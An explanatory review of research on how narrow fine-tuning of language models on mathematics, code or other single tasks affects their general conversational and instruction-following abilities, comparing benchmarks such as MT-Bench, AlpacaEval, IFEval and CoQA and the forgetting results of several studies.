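# Fine-tuning on mathematics or other narrow data and its effect on general conversation

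## What narrow fine-tuning is and how conversation is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually to make it better at one job. It is narrow when all the training examples come from one domain or one kind of task, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model normally gets better at that job, but the effect on its other abilities is harder to predict. For many users, those abilities are mostly conversational, such as explaining, advising, drafting and answering follow-up questions.

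Suppose a developer trains a chat assistant on 20,000 solved mathematics problems, and someone then asks it for a lentil soup recipe or for advice about a flatmate who hasn't paid the rent. The assistant might answer exactly as it would have before. It might also write the recipe as a derivation with "40 minutes" in a box at the end, or write two pages when the user wanted five lines. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real case. They fine-tuned chat models to estimate the nutrients in meals from English descriptions. When one of these models was given "Hello, world!" instead of a meal description, it returned a carbohydrate figure. The original model correctly treated the message as unrelated to food.

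### From base model to specialised model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model is trained only to predict the next token, on a very large body of text. It can continue a passage, but it hasn't been trained to respond to a question with an answer. A chat model is trained further to answer users' requests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, followed by a request for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model, produced three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment.

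The parent model is the model a developer starts from when making a specialised one, and it can be of either type. Papers use these terms loosely. Tang and colleagues use "pretrained model" as shorthand for parents that are chat models, and Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write "base" for the starting model in their formulas.

In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, each training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the answer becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities of the answer's tokens:

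L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

Each term in the loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. For example, the answer to the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" might be two tokens, "56" and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives "56" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker only 0.2, because chat models usually go on to explain, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. If further training raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33.

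The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real effect. SFT trains form along with content because the loss doesn't distinguish between them. In this example, about three quarters of the improvement came from the end marker, that is, from stopping after a bare number, and only a quarter came from the arithmetic. No term in the sum concerns soup or flatmates, so any change in the answers about them is a side effect of changing weights that all of the model's answers share.

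Studies also differ in where the training answers come from and how much of the model is changed. Off-policy data are answers written by people or other models, so they may be quite unlike anything the model would have produced. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, as in reinforcement learning, where a reward determines which answers become more likely. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

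### Losing an ability and never acquiring it

Studies often conflate two questions. If the parent is a chat model, the question is whether mathematics training reduced its ability to converse. If the parent is a base model, which had much less of that ability to lose, the question is whether training on mathematics alone ever produces it. A specialised model that handles the flatmate question badly looks the same in both cases, but the explanation differs and the remedy probably does too.

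In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA base models on mathematics, code, conversations or mixtures of these, and measured general ability with a conversation test. Because they started from base models, a low score for a mathematics-only model would mean that mathematics had not taught it to converse, and would be little evidence of forgetting.

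A base model can lose some abilities and fail to acquire others in the same training run. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also trained a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone, but they describe the effects of SFT as forgetting. This is partly justified, because the model already satisfied more than two thirds of the instructions in one of their tests before any fine-tuning, so it had some ability to follow instructions that it could lose.

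Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, similarly distinguish retaining old abilities from acquiring new ones. They chose base models for their own mathematics-only training because the effects of earlier chat training are hard to separate from those of the new data. That seems a good reason, but it means their experiments do not test what happens to a finished assistant.

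To test whether narrow fine-tuning damages a chat model's conversational ability, a study should compare the model with its parent chat model before the extra training. To test whether narrow fine-tuning teaches a base model to converse, a study can compare the result with the original base model, but that is a low bar. A comparison with the same base model trained on conversations, or on a mixture, is more informative.

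### Gain and retention as numbers

Joshi and colleagues define in-domain gain as the model's score on the new task after training minus the parent model's score on it. Retention is the same difference for the average score on tests outside the domain. If an assistant goes from 40% to 65% on a mathematics test and from an average of 72% to 64% on the other tests, its gain is 25 percentage points and its retention is −8. A retention of zero means that the average held steady, and a negative number means forgetting. Forgetting here refers only to the fall in the score, since a different prompt might still bring out the ability.

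The retention suite that Joshi and colleagues use has nine categories, including coding, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. None of them measures the quality of an ordinary open-ended reply, so a model could keep its average score and still become tiresome to talk to.

Huan and colleagues instead divide each change in score by the starting score, so a fall from 10 to 5 is a loss of 50% and a fall from 80 to 75 is a loss of about 6%. Their Transferability Index is the average relative change outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. A model that lost 10% outside mathematics gets −10 if its mathematics score doubled, and −250 if its mathematics score rose by only 4%. A very negative index can therefore result from a large loss outside mathematics or just a small gain in mathematics.

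### Four tests of conversation

General conversational ability is how well a model answers varied, open-ended requests over one or more turns. No single test measures all of it, and studies of narrow fine-tuning mostly rely on four tests that each measure part of it.

**MT-Bench**, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, consists of 80 two-turn questions. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, a strong language model (originally GPT-4), scores each turn out of 10, and the final score is the average over all 160 turns. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and GPT-4 8.99.

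Ten of the 80 questions are mathematics, and another 20 are reasoning and coding. This mix makes it harder to judge conversation in a model fine-tuned on mathematics. If the model gained four points on the mathematics questions and lost half a point in each of the seven other categories, its overall score would rise slightly, and a reader would conclude that its conversation had not suffered.

The judge also has weaknesses. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (81%). But when Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating their lists in other words, two of the three judge models they tested preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while the third, GPT-4, did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, which fell to 3 when it was given a reference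 solution. Newer judges are much better at mathematics than these 2023 models, but scores from different judges are still not interchangeable.

**AlpacaEval** tests single-turn responses. The tested model and a fixed baseline model each answer 805 requests, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model as good as the baseline gets 50%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much answer length affects the win rate. Prompting the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and prompting it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%, with no change to the weights. Fine-tuning on terse or very long solutions can change a model's typical answer length, and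 so change the score substantially for reasons that have little to do with conversation.

The remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. Setting the length difference to zero gives a length-controlled win rate, which narrowed the spread to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

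Ren and colleagues use AlpacaEval but report an average reward-model score rather than a win rate. A reward model is trained to put a number on the quality of an answer. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for automatic judges, points out that reward models score each answer independently, whereas pairwise judges compare two. Reward-model scores can be negative and have no natural unit, so readers cannot get a win rate from them, and the length correction does not apply.

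*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced **IFEval**, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, so no judge is needed. There are 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, answering in JSON or finishing with a given phrase. The strict score checks the answer as written. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes the first line, the last line or the bold and italic marks, since a model might otherwise fail for opening with "Sure, here it is:".

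Papers also report scores in two ways, as the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction or as the share of individual instructions it followed. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 77% by the first measure and 84% by the second. Tang and colleagues use the first, while Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues use the second. Even with the same measure, Qwen3-14B-Base before fine-tuning scored 69.2% in Huan and colleagues' evaluation and 64.2% in Ren and colleagues', so a difference of a few points between papers means little.

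Tang and colleagues report that specialised models tend to score lower on IFEval than their chat parents, but a lower score does not necessarily mean worse dialogue. One sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words, and the program counts the words without checking the name. Another asks for a funny name for a time zone, but the program does not check whether the name is funny. Nonsense can pass if it is the right length, while warm, accurate advice fails if it contains a forbidden comma. Habits from mathematics training could lower scores in particular, because a boxed result at the end breaks an instruction to finish with an exact phrase, and visible working can exceed a word limit that the final answer alone would have met. These failures matter to a user who needed JSON or two short paragraphs, but they are a different problem from confused or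 unkind replies.

**CoQA** is the only one of the four with long exchanges. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, collected 127,000 questions from conversations about short passages. The conversations average 15 turns, and many of the questions make sense only in context. For example, a passage about Jessica's 80th birthday is followed by "How many?" and "Who?", both about her visitors. Answers average 2.7 words, and the original score measures the word overlap between a model's answer and answers that people gave, which penalises chattiness. If the reference answer is "Three" and the model writes "She is expecting three visitors, Annie, Melanie and Josh", only one word in nine matches. Precision is 1/9, recall is 1, and the F1 score that combines them is 0.2, even though the answer is correct and arguably friendlier.

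The model also doesn't have to cope with its own earlier mistakes, because the previous turns contain the reference answers. The questions require little memory of the conversation. When Reddy and colleagues gave people very short questions from the set, those who saw only the last two turns did almost as well as those who saw the whole conversation (85.3 against 86.4).

Later studies score CoQA in at least two different ways. Huan and colleagues report accuracy from automatic evaluation software, while Tang and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether the answer to the last question is correct. Before any narrow training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.0 by the first method, and the parent models in Tang and colleagues' coding experiments averaged 95.9 by the second. The models differ too, but the gap is so wide that much of it probably comes from the scoring.

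Long answers can also distort any of these tests. A model trained on long reasoning traces, which are answers with extended working, checks and false starts before the solution, may write thousands of tokens before it reaches its solution. If the evaluation has a tight token limit, the answer is cut off and counts as a failure. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens for prompt and answer together on most of their tests. Where a study sets a much lower limit, truncation may explain some of the apparent loss.

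## What specialised models lose compared with the chat models they came from

Tang and colleagues measured how much 19 specialised models had lost by giving them the same tests as the chat models they came from. Eight of the specialised models were trained on English mathematical reasoning traces and eight on coding tasks. Other groups had released these 16 popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Tang and colleagues trained the other three themselves, to estimate the nutrients in meals. Their paper is mainly about a remedy, in which the original chat model is given the specialised model's response before it answers.

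| Test | Chat parent | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (8 pairs)** | | |
| AIME 2024, competition problems | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| MathIF, correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| MathIF, every format rule followed | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| MGSM, "answer" written in the user's language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| **Coding (8 pairs)** | | |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 |
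| IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| CoQA, last question of a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| SQuAD2.0, questions on English passages | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| FQuAD2.0, questions on French passages | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| ACPBench, planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| **Nutrition (3 pairs)** | | |
| Average error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Answers in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Recognises input that isn't food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

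Scores on the general tests fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. The nutrition models make that average much larger. For the mathematics and coding models alone, the average fall is 23.7 points.

### Mathematics models

The original chat models solved three or four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems on average, while the mathematics models trained from them solved about 17. Over the same training, the average score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 71.3% to 52.7%.

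Few IFEval prompts involve mathematics, but MathIF suggests that specialised models also follow instructions less reliably in mathematics. It consists of 420 mathematics problems with format rules attached, such as writing only in lower case or highlighting at least two sections. On average, the specialised models answered 65.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 40.6% for their parents, but followed every rule in 21.3% of answers, compared with 50.1%. They did both in 15.1% of answers, compared with 21.1% for their parents, so they were worse even at mathematics for someone who needed both.

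Only about 23% of the correct answers followed all the rules, compared with 21% of all answers, so getting stuck on hard problems doesn't explain the broken rules.

One MathIF problem requires the model to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1, without using capital letters in the response. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the parent of the mathematics model OpenThinker2-32B, kept to lower case but made an arithmetic error and answered −8x + 3. OpenThinker2-32B gave the correct answer, −13x + 3, but capitalised its sentences and called the remainder R. Both responses fail the combined test, which requires a correct answer that also follows the instruction, though most people would much prefer OpenThinker2-32B's response.

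The MGSM result is also about form. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in ten languages, and Tang and colleagues checked whether the model introduced its result with the word for "answer" in the language of the question. The fall from 90.6% to 50.2% does not measure whether the mathematics was right, but it suggests that the models had become less likely to match the user's language, which matters in any conversation outside English.

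### Coding and nutrition models

The coding models lost more on IFEval than the mathematics models did, and they lost 33.7 points on CoQA, the only test in the table that involves a dialogue. One model, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-14B, fell 73.4 points on CoQA. Taken at face value, that drop means the model had almost lost the ability to answer a simple question about a passage it had just been given.

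The length of the responses may also explain part of the loss. On CoQA, where reference answers average under three words, the coding models generated an average of 13,021 tokens per response. Some responses probably reached the 32,768-token limit or fell into a loop before giving an answer. Tang and colleagues say that such failures were generally rare, but the only rate they give is 3.7%, for the mathematics models on MathIF, where responses were about half as long. A model that produces 10,000 words of reasoning before a short answer is a worse assistant, but it may still understand the conversation well and simply reason for too long.

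Tang and colleagues also made a coding counterpart of MathIF by adding one sentence to each LiveCodeBench problem, asking for exactly three lines of comments. After fine-tuning, compliance fell from 31.5% to 19.1%, but the share of responses that were both correct and compliant rose from 6.4% to 15.2%. The parent models had solved only 17.3% of the problems, compared with 53.8% after fine-tuning, so the gain in correctness outweighed the loss in compliance. The smallest mathematics model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, shows the same pattern on MathIF, where the share that did both rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. Whether a specialised model is better or worse than its parent at solving a problem while following an added instruction depends heavily on how weak the parent was in that domain.

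The nutrition models show the most extreme losses, and their training is the best documented. Tang and colleagues took three chat models, Gemma-4-E4B-it, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and trained every weight on 40,000 meal descriptions for ten passes. The prompt included instructions to reply in the language of the description and to say so if the input had nothing to do with food. But every training input was a meal description in English, so a model could reproduce the training answers perfectly while ignoring both instructions.

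That seems to be roughly what the models learned. Their average error on English meals more than halved, and they also became more accurate on meals described in other languages. But they answered in the user's language only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. One of them is the model that answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of non-food inputs before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards.

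The scoring was crude, since a program searched each response for stock phrases such as "contributes about" and counted a match as English or as an invented estimate. The non-food inputs were IFEval prompts pasted into the slot for the meal, with all the nutrition instructions still around them. The results show that the models stopped obeying instructions that their training examples had never required them to follow. The tests didn't measure how the same models would answer "Hello, world!" on its own.

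### Default behaviour and follow-up questions

Most of these tests have a right answer or a rule that software can check. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) covers more of what a user would notice, including how long and complete a model's answers are, when it refuses, and whether it keeps to earlier instructions when the user asks a follow-up question.

Thede and colleagues started from seven chat models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical and half general instructions, so by the usual definition the data were mixed. The training was also gentle, with one pass over the data and a learning rate a tenth of the one Tang and colleagues used for nutrition. They compared each model with its parent on 28 benchmarks and report changes relative to the parent's score, not in percentage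 points.

Common benchmarks can miss much of this loss. After legal training (the method is not specified for this example), the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores barely changed on a test of factual knowledge (+0.4%) and on IFEval (+0.7%), but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

Across the legal models, SFT had its largest effects on default behaviour, and these differed greatly between families:

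| Change after SFT on legal data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Key points covered | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift from the parent model as forgetting, but acknowledge that some of these changes may be welcome. A law firm, for example, may well prefer shorter answers without emojis. The fall in key points covered is harder to defend, because the answers left out more of what a good reference answer contained.

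On follow-up questions, scores fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. A judge model read the earlier exchange and scored whether the new answer followed previous instructions and used the context. This test is closer to real dialogue than anything in the 19-pair comparison, but it covers only 235 conversations and measures consistency more than whether the reply was helpful or pleasant to read.

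Another result from Thede and colleagues bears more directly on conversational quality, although they treat it as a check on the medical training. A judge model chose between the answers of each fine-tuned model and its parent, without knowing which was which, to questions in the style of an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. After SFT on medical data, the fine-tuned models won between 8.9% (Llama 8B) and 42.2% (Qwen 80B) of the comparisons. So in the judge's view, medical training made all seven models worse at answering people's medical questions.

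The training data probably explain much of this, since they included flashcards and classification exercises, which call for short answers. Judge models also tend to give longer answers higher scores, and Thede and colleagues don't report a correction for length. Even so, the result is a useful warning that a model can learn medical material and still give less satisfying medical advice than before.

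### Much less forgetting on multiple-choice tests

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 widely used combinations of model and training method and found far less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had led them to expect.

Harmon and colleagues compared results question by question on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, because an average can hide losses. A model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. They separately counted the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards (forgetting) and those it got wrong before and right afterwards, which they call backward transfer.

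Some answers flip only because the model was guessing, so they subtract an estimate of how often that happens. With k options, a model that guesses is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If its accuracy is a₁ before training and a₂ after, the expected share of lucky guesses that turn into errors is:

chance forgetting = (1 − a₁) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of the questions going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Chance forgetting is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30, or 2%, so the adjusted forgetting is 13%. Subtracting the same 2% from the share of questions that went from wrong to right leaves 3%. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, but it needs only the two accuracies.

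This study includes four of the mathematics models that Tang and colleagues examined, so the two studies' conclusions about them can be compared.

| Model | Correct and compliant on MathIF, parent → specialised (Tang and colleagues) | Right before, wrong after (Harmon and colleagues) | Wrong before, right after (Harmon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO (32B) | 31.9% → 22.9% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
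| OpenThinker2-32B | 31.9% → 20.2% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| s1.1-32B | 31.9% → 17.6% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 17.4% → 13.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% |

All four models got worse at solving a problem in the required format but gained more correct multiple-choice answers than they lost. Forgetting in the 32B models was also small compared with the 6.7% caused, by the same measure, by the earlier instruction tuning that turned the Qwen2.5 32B base model into the chat model they came from.

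Some losses that matter for conversation still do not show in the averages. OpenThinker3-7B gained most in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. On questions about language, which include sarcasm and everyday social situations, it lost 12.7% and gained 6.8%. In the group labelled culture, which has one set of questions about sport and another about film recommendations, it lost 16.4% and gained 4.0%.

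### Whether narrow data explains the difference

Both studies tested these four models, so their disagreement must come from the tests rather than the training data. Harmon and colleagues ask for a letter on the last line and give credit if it is correct, which mostly measures whether the model still knows things and can reason about them. MathIF and IFEval measure whether it adapts its answer to a new set of rules each time. The models seem to have kept their knowledge but lost some of their ability to adapt to new rules.

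Narrowness might still explain why some specialised models forget more than others. Harmon and colleagues found much more forgetting in two coding models, 17.7% at 7B and 14.9% at 14B, with gains of only 6.7% and 5.8%. They suggest that the coding models' narrower data is responsible, and that the OpenThinker models did better because of their broad mix of domains. (This also means that not all of the eight "mathematics" models in the 19-pair comparison learned from mathematics alone.)

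But when Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that much of the coding models' apparent forgetting may come from how the answers were formatted. The models often put their answer inside Python code, and when the options were numbers, they sometimes gave the number instead of the letter the prompt asked for. The amount of forgetting the study measured therefore depends on how well the software extracts answers. Base models further pretrained on code also seemed to have forgotten a lot when prompted like chat models, but much less when the prompt included worked examples of the answer format.

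LIMO's results are another reason to doubt that narrow training data is the main cause. Tang and colleagues class it as a model trained on mathematical reasoning, yet Harmon and colleagues found that it forgot less than any OpenThinker model. It also lost less on MathIF than OpenThinker2-32B, which has the same parent and supposedly benefits from broader data. Harmon and colleagues attribute the low forgetting of LIMO and s1.1 to their small training sets, which leave the parent's knowledge largely intact.

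Comparisons of released models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in the domains and quantity of their data, the teacher model that wrote the training answers, the training settings and the number of training stages. Comparing a model before and after training shows the effect of the whole training run, but not which part caused it. The pairs also aren't independent, since the 16 mathematics and coding models come from only six parents, all in the Qwen2.5 family, and four of the mathematics models share one parent. Results from Qwen may not apply to other families, since Llama and Gemma changed much more than Qwen in several of Thede and colleagues' tests.

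Thede and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness more directly by replacing their legal mixture with an equal amount of data from Tulu 3, a large general-purpose collection, while keeping the models, method and settings the same. The general data caused less forgetting on some measures and more on others, whereas it should have caused less on all of them if legal content were the problem. With general data the models covered more of the key points and kept to output formats better, but they did slightly worse at mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and refused fewer unsafe requests. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also helped some abilities and hurt others.

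This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a chat model's habits even when the data are broad. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, because legal instruction data differ greatly from solutions thousands of tokens long, and the gentle training may have made any effect of the data harder to see.

The training method made a clearer difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and uses a frozen copy of the parent model to limit how far the new model departs from it. Thede and colleagues ran DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. DPO reduced scores by about 2.7% on average, while SFT reduced them by up to 12.7%. Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. For the Llama models, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to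 1.7%.

Results for reinforcement learning are similar. Tang and colleagues compared 11 models trained by reinforcement learning, several of them for mathematics, with the models they came from. The average IFEval score was 42.8% before this training and 42.6% after. The original models were already reasoning models with low scores, so their scores had less room to fall, but the result shows that specialised training needn't make instruction following worse.

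Thede and colleagues also tried to limit how much SFT changes the weights, both by merging the fine-tuned model's weights with its parent's and by using LoRA, where a lower rank allows less change. Both methods reduced forgetting but also reduced the improvement on legal tasks. When Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker3-7B with its parent, the resulting model often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer, though the same approach with the earlier OpenThinker-7B brought a small overall improvement.

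## Base models trained only on mathematics or another single task

Base models fine-tuned only on mathematics can often respond sensibly to ordinary requests, even though they have had no chat training. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that such models usually don't turn requests into sums or ramble as base models do. They asked a model fine-tuned only on school mathematics how US states got their names, and it replied in ordinary English, sorting the names by origin. Some of the facts were wrong (it listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes), but the reply was recognisably an answer.

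Hewitt and colleagues trained separate copies of two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on five tasks. The mathematics data were 1,000 school word problems with short worked solutions from GSM8K. The other tasks were writing Python code from a description, a poem from its title, a recipe from the name of a dish, and the moves of a chess game from the two players' ratings. For comparison, they trained both base models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen answers. A judge model compared each single-task model's AlpacaEval answers with those of the LIMA model built on the same base, using the length correction.

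| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B, win rate against LIMA model | OLMo-7B, win rate against LIMA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA answers without the requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

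A model as good as the LIMA model would win 50% of comparisons. In Hewitt and colleagues' experience, typical base-model output wins a low single-digit percentage, and models that give reasonable answers win more than about 10%. So the mathematics models answer general requests, but clearly less well than models trained on varied requests. Dong and colleagues' mathematics-only LLaMA models also scored low on MT-Bench. OLMo's higher win rate doesn't mean it became a better assistant than Llama, because OLMo was compared with a LIMA version of OLMo, and Llama with a LIMA version of Llama.

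The researchers chose the length of training to suit conversation, trying between 5 and 20 passes over each dataset and keeping the number that gave the best answers to 56 general requests. The training was also light, since even 20 passes over 1,000 problems, at 64 examples per update, make only about 310 updates. A developer who trained for longer to get the highest possible mathematics score might end up with a model that is worse at conversation. AlpacaEval tests only a single reply, so these results don't show how well the models handle follow-up questions.

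### When the mathematics style appears

GSM8K solutions are easy to recognise. They put calculations in double angle brackets and end with four hash signs and the answer. To find out when a mathematics-trained model used this style, Hewitt and colleagues gave it the requests from LIMA and compared texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each request they calculated:

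prompt similarity = similarity of the request to GSM8K problems

style score = similarity of the answer to GSM8K solutions − similarity of the answer to LIMA answers

For example, an answer with a similarity of 0.7 to the GSM8K solutions and 0.5 to the LIMA answers has a style score of +0.2, so it looks more like a mathematics solution than a general answer. If the two similarities were 0.4 and 0.7, the score would be −0.3.

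The model answered requests very similar to the training problems in the GSM8K style, including its notation. It answered most other requests normally, but added an odd leftover such as "####1" at the end.

The same pattern may help explain why Tang and colleagues' nutrition models gave carbohydrate figures for inputs that weren't food, since most of the surrounding prompt resembled their training data. But the nutrition training was also far heavier, so this similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

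Hewitt and colleagues conclude from this that companies shouldn't assume a model they trained for one task will stick to it when a user asks for something else. They recommend testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot, including for safety.

### Why chess was different

The chess models replied to almost everything with a chess game. One answered a question about the names of US states with 1. e4 e5 and continued the game from there. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most chess games start with one of a few moves, so training can make "1. e4" a very likely start to any reply. Once the model has written that, the most probable continuation is more chess moves.

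Recipes also started predictably, with a hyphen before the first ingredient. The recipe-trained model began its answer about US states with a hyphen, but then wrote a somewhat coherent list of states. Almost any text can follow a hyphen, whereas an explanation of how Connecticut got its name could hardly follow the chess moves "1. e4 e5".

How much the response depends on the prompt could matter as much. Two player ratings give very little information about which moves will follow, so a model can learn to write plausible games while almost ignoring the prompt. It can't do that with the mathematics problems, because the solution depends on details such as how many clips Natalia sold in April. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test either explanation. One way to do so would be to train on chess games that start from unusual positions described in the prompt.

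### How little has to change

The models trained on LIMA answers without the requests came much closer to parity than any single-task model. Hewitt and colleagues call this method response tuning. They replaced each request with an empty string, so the loss involved p(y) instead of p(y | x), and training never connected an answer to its question. Hewitt expected this to produce a nonsense model, according to a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*.

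Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways information about the requests might have leaked into the training data or format. About a tenth of the LIMA answers begin by rephrasing the question, but removing these openings left OLMo's win rate almost the same, at 43.3%. Replacing the "user" and "assistant" labels in the training format with A and B lowered Llama's win rate only slightly, to 41.8%.

The base models had already learned much of the link between requests and answers. Given a request, Llama-2-7B assigned the real answer a higher probability than the answer to a randomly chosen other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After training on LIMA, the figure was 77.4%. The test compares the total probability of each answer, which favours short answers and may explain why neither figure is closer to 100%.

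A base model can therefore assign a higher probability to the right answer than to a wrong one and still fail to give it, because other text is more probable than either. For example, it might follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. Fine-tuning may only need to make those other continuations less likely.

To see how simple such a change could be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and applied them to Llama-2-7B without training it at all. The rules give every possible next token w a score r(w), and the new probability is:

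new probability of w = base probability of w × e^r(w) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules are:

1. Add 15 × n / 250 to the score of the end marker, where n is the length of the answer so far in tokens.
2. Change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model often used such words to refuse requests for no good reason. List marks, headings and exclamation marks get +1.
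3. Subtract 1.5 from the score of every token that the answer has already used.

Suppose the base model gives the end marker a probability of 1% and "The", which the answer has already used, 40%. The other 59% belongs to tokens whose weights the rules don't change. After 20 tokens, the first rule multiplies the end marker's weight by e^1.2, or about 3.3, and the third multiplies the weight of "The" by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. The chance of stopping rises from 1% to about 5%. After 100 tokens, the end marker's multiplier is e^6, or about 403, and the chance of stopping is about 86%.

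With these rules, the base model's win rate against the LIMA model rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, slightly above the mathematics model's 23.7%. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. The rules contain no information about kickball, but the adapted model still gave a decent explanation of the game when a user asked how to play it.

This makes the mathematics result less surprising. GSM8K solutions are short, end when they are complete and don't repeat the prompt's formatting, so training on them could make some of the same changes. But the similar win rates don't prove that it does. Hewitt's blog post says that single-task training "probably" doesn't teach these rules, and presents them only as proof that a simple change can be enough. The researchers also chose the rules by looking at answers to general requests, so they already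 knew which bad habits to suppress.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what a base model gains when it is turned into an aligned assistant, and adds only that part back to the base model. This accounts for much of the improvement, but the fully aligned model is still better, particularly on school mathematics and a test of truthfulness. The mathematics-trained model's answer about US states seems to fit this pattern, since it had the form of a good answer but contained some wrong facts.

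### How varied the instructions need to be

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models on a simple artificial task, replacing one string of letters with another. Whether a model could apply a new rule depended on how many different rules it had trained on, even if it had seen very few examples of each. This seems at odds with the evidence that 1,000 mathematics problems can get a base model to answer general requests.

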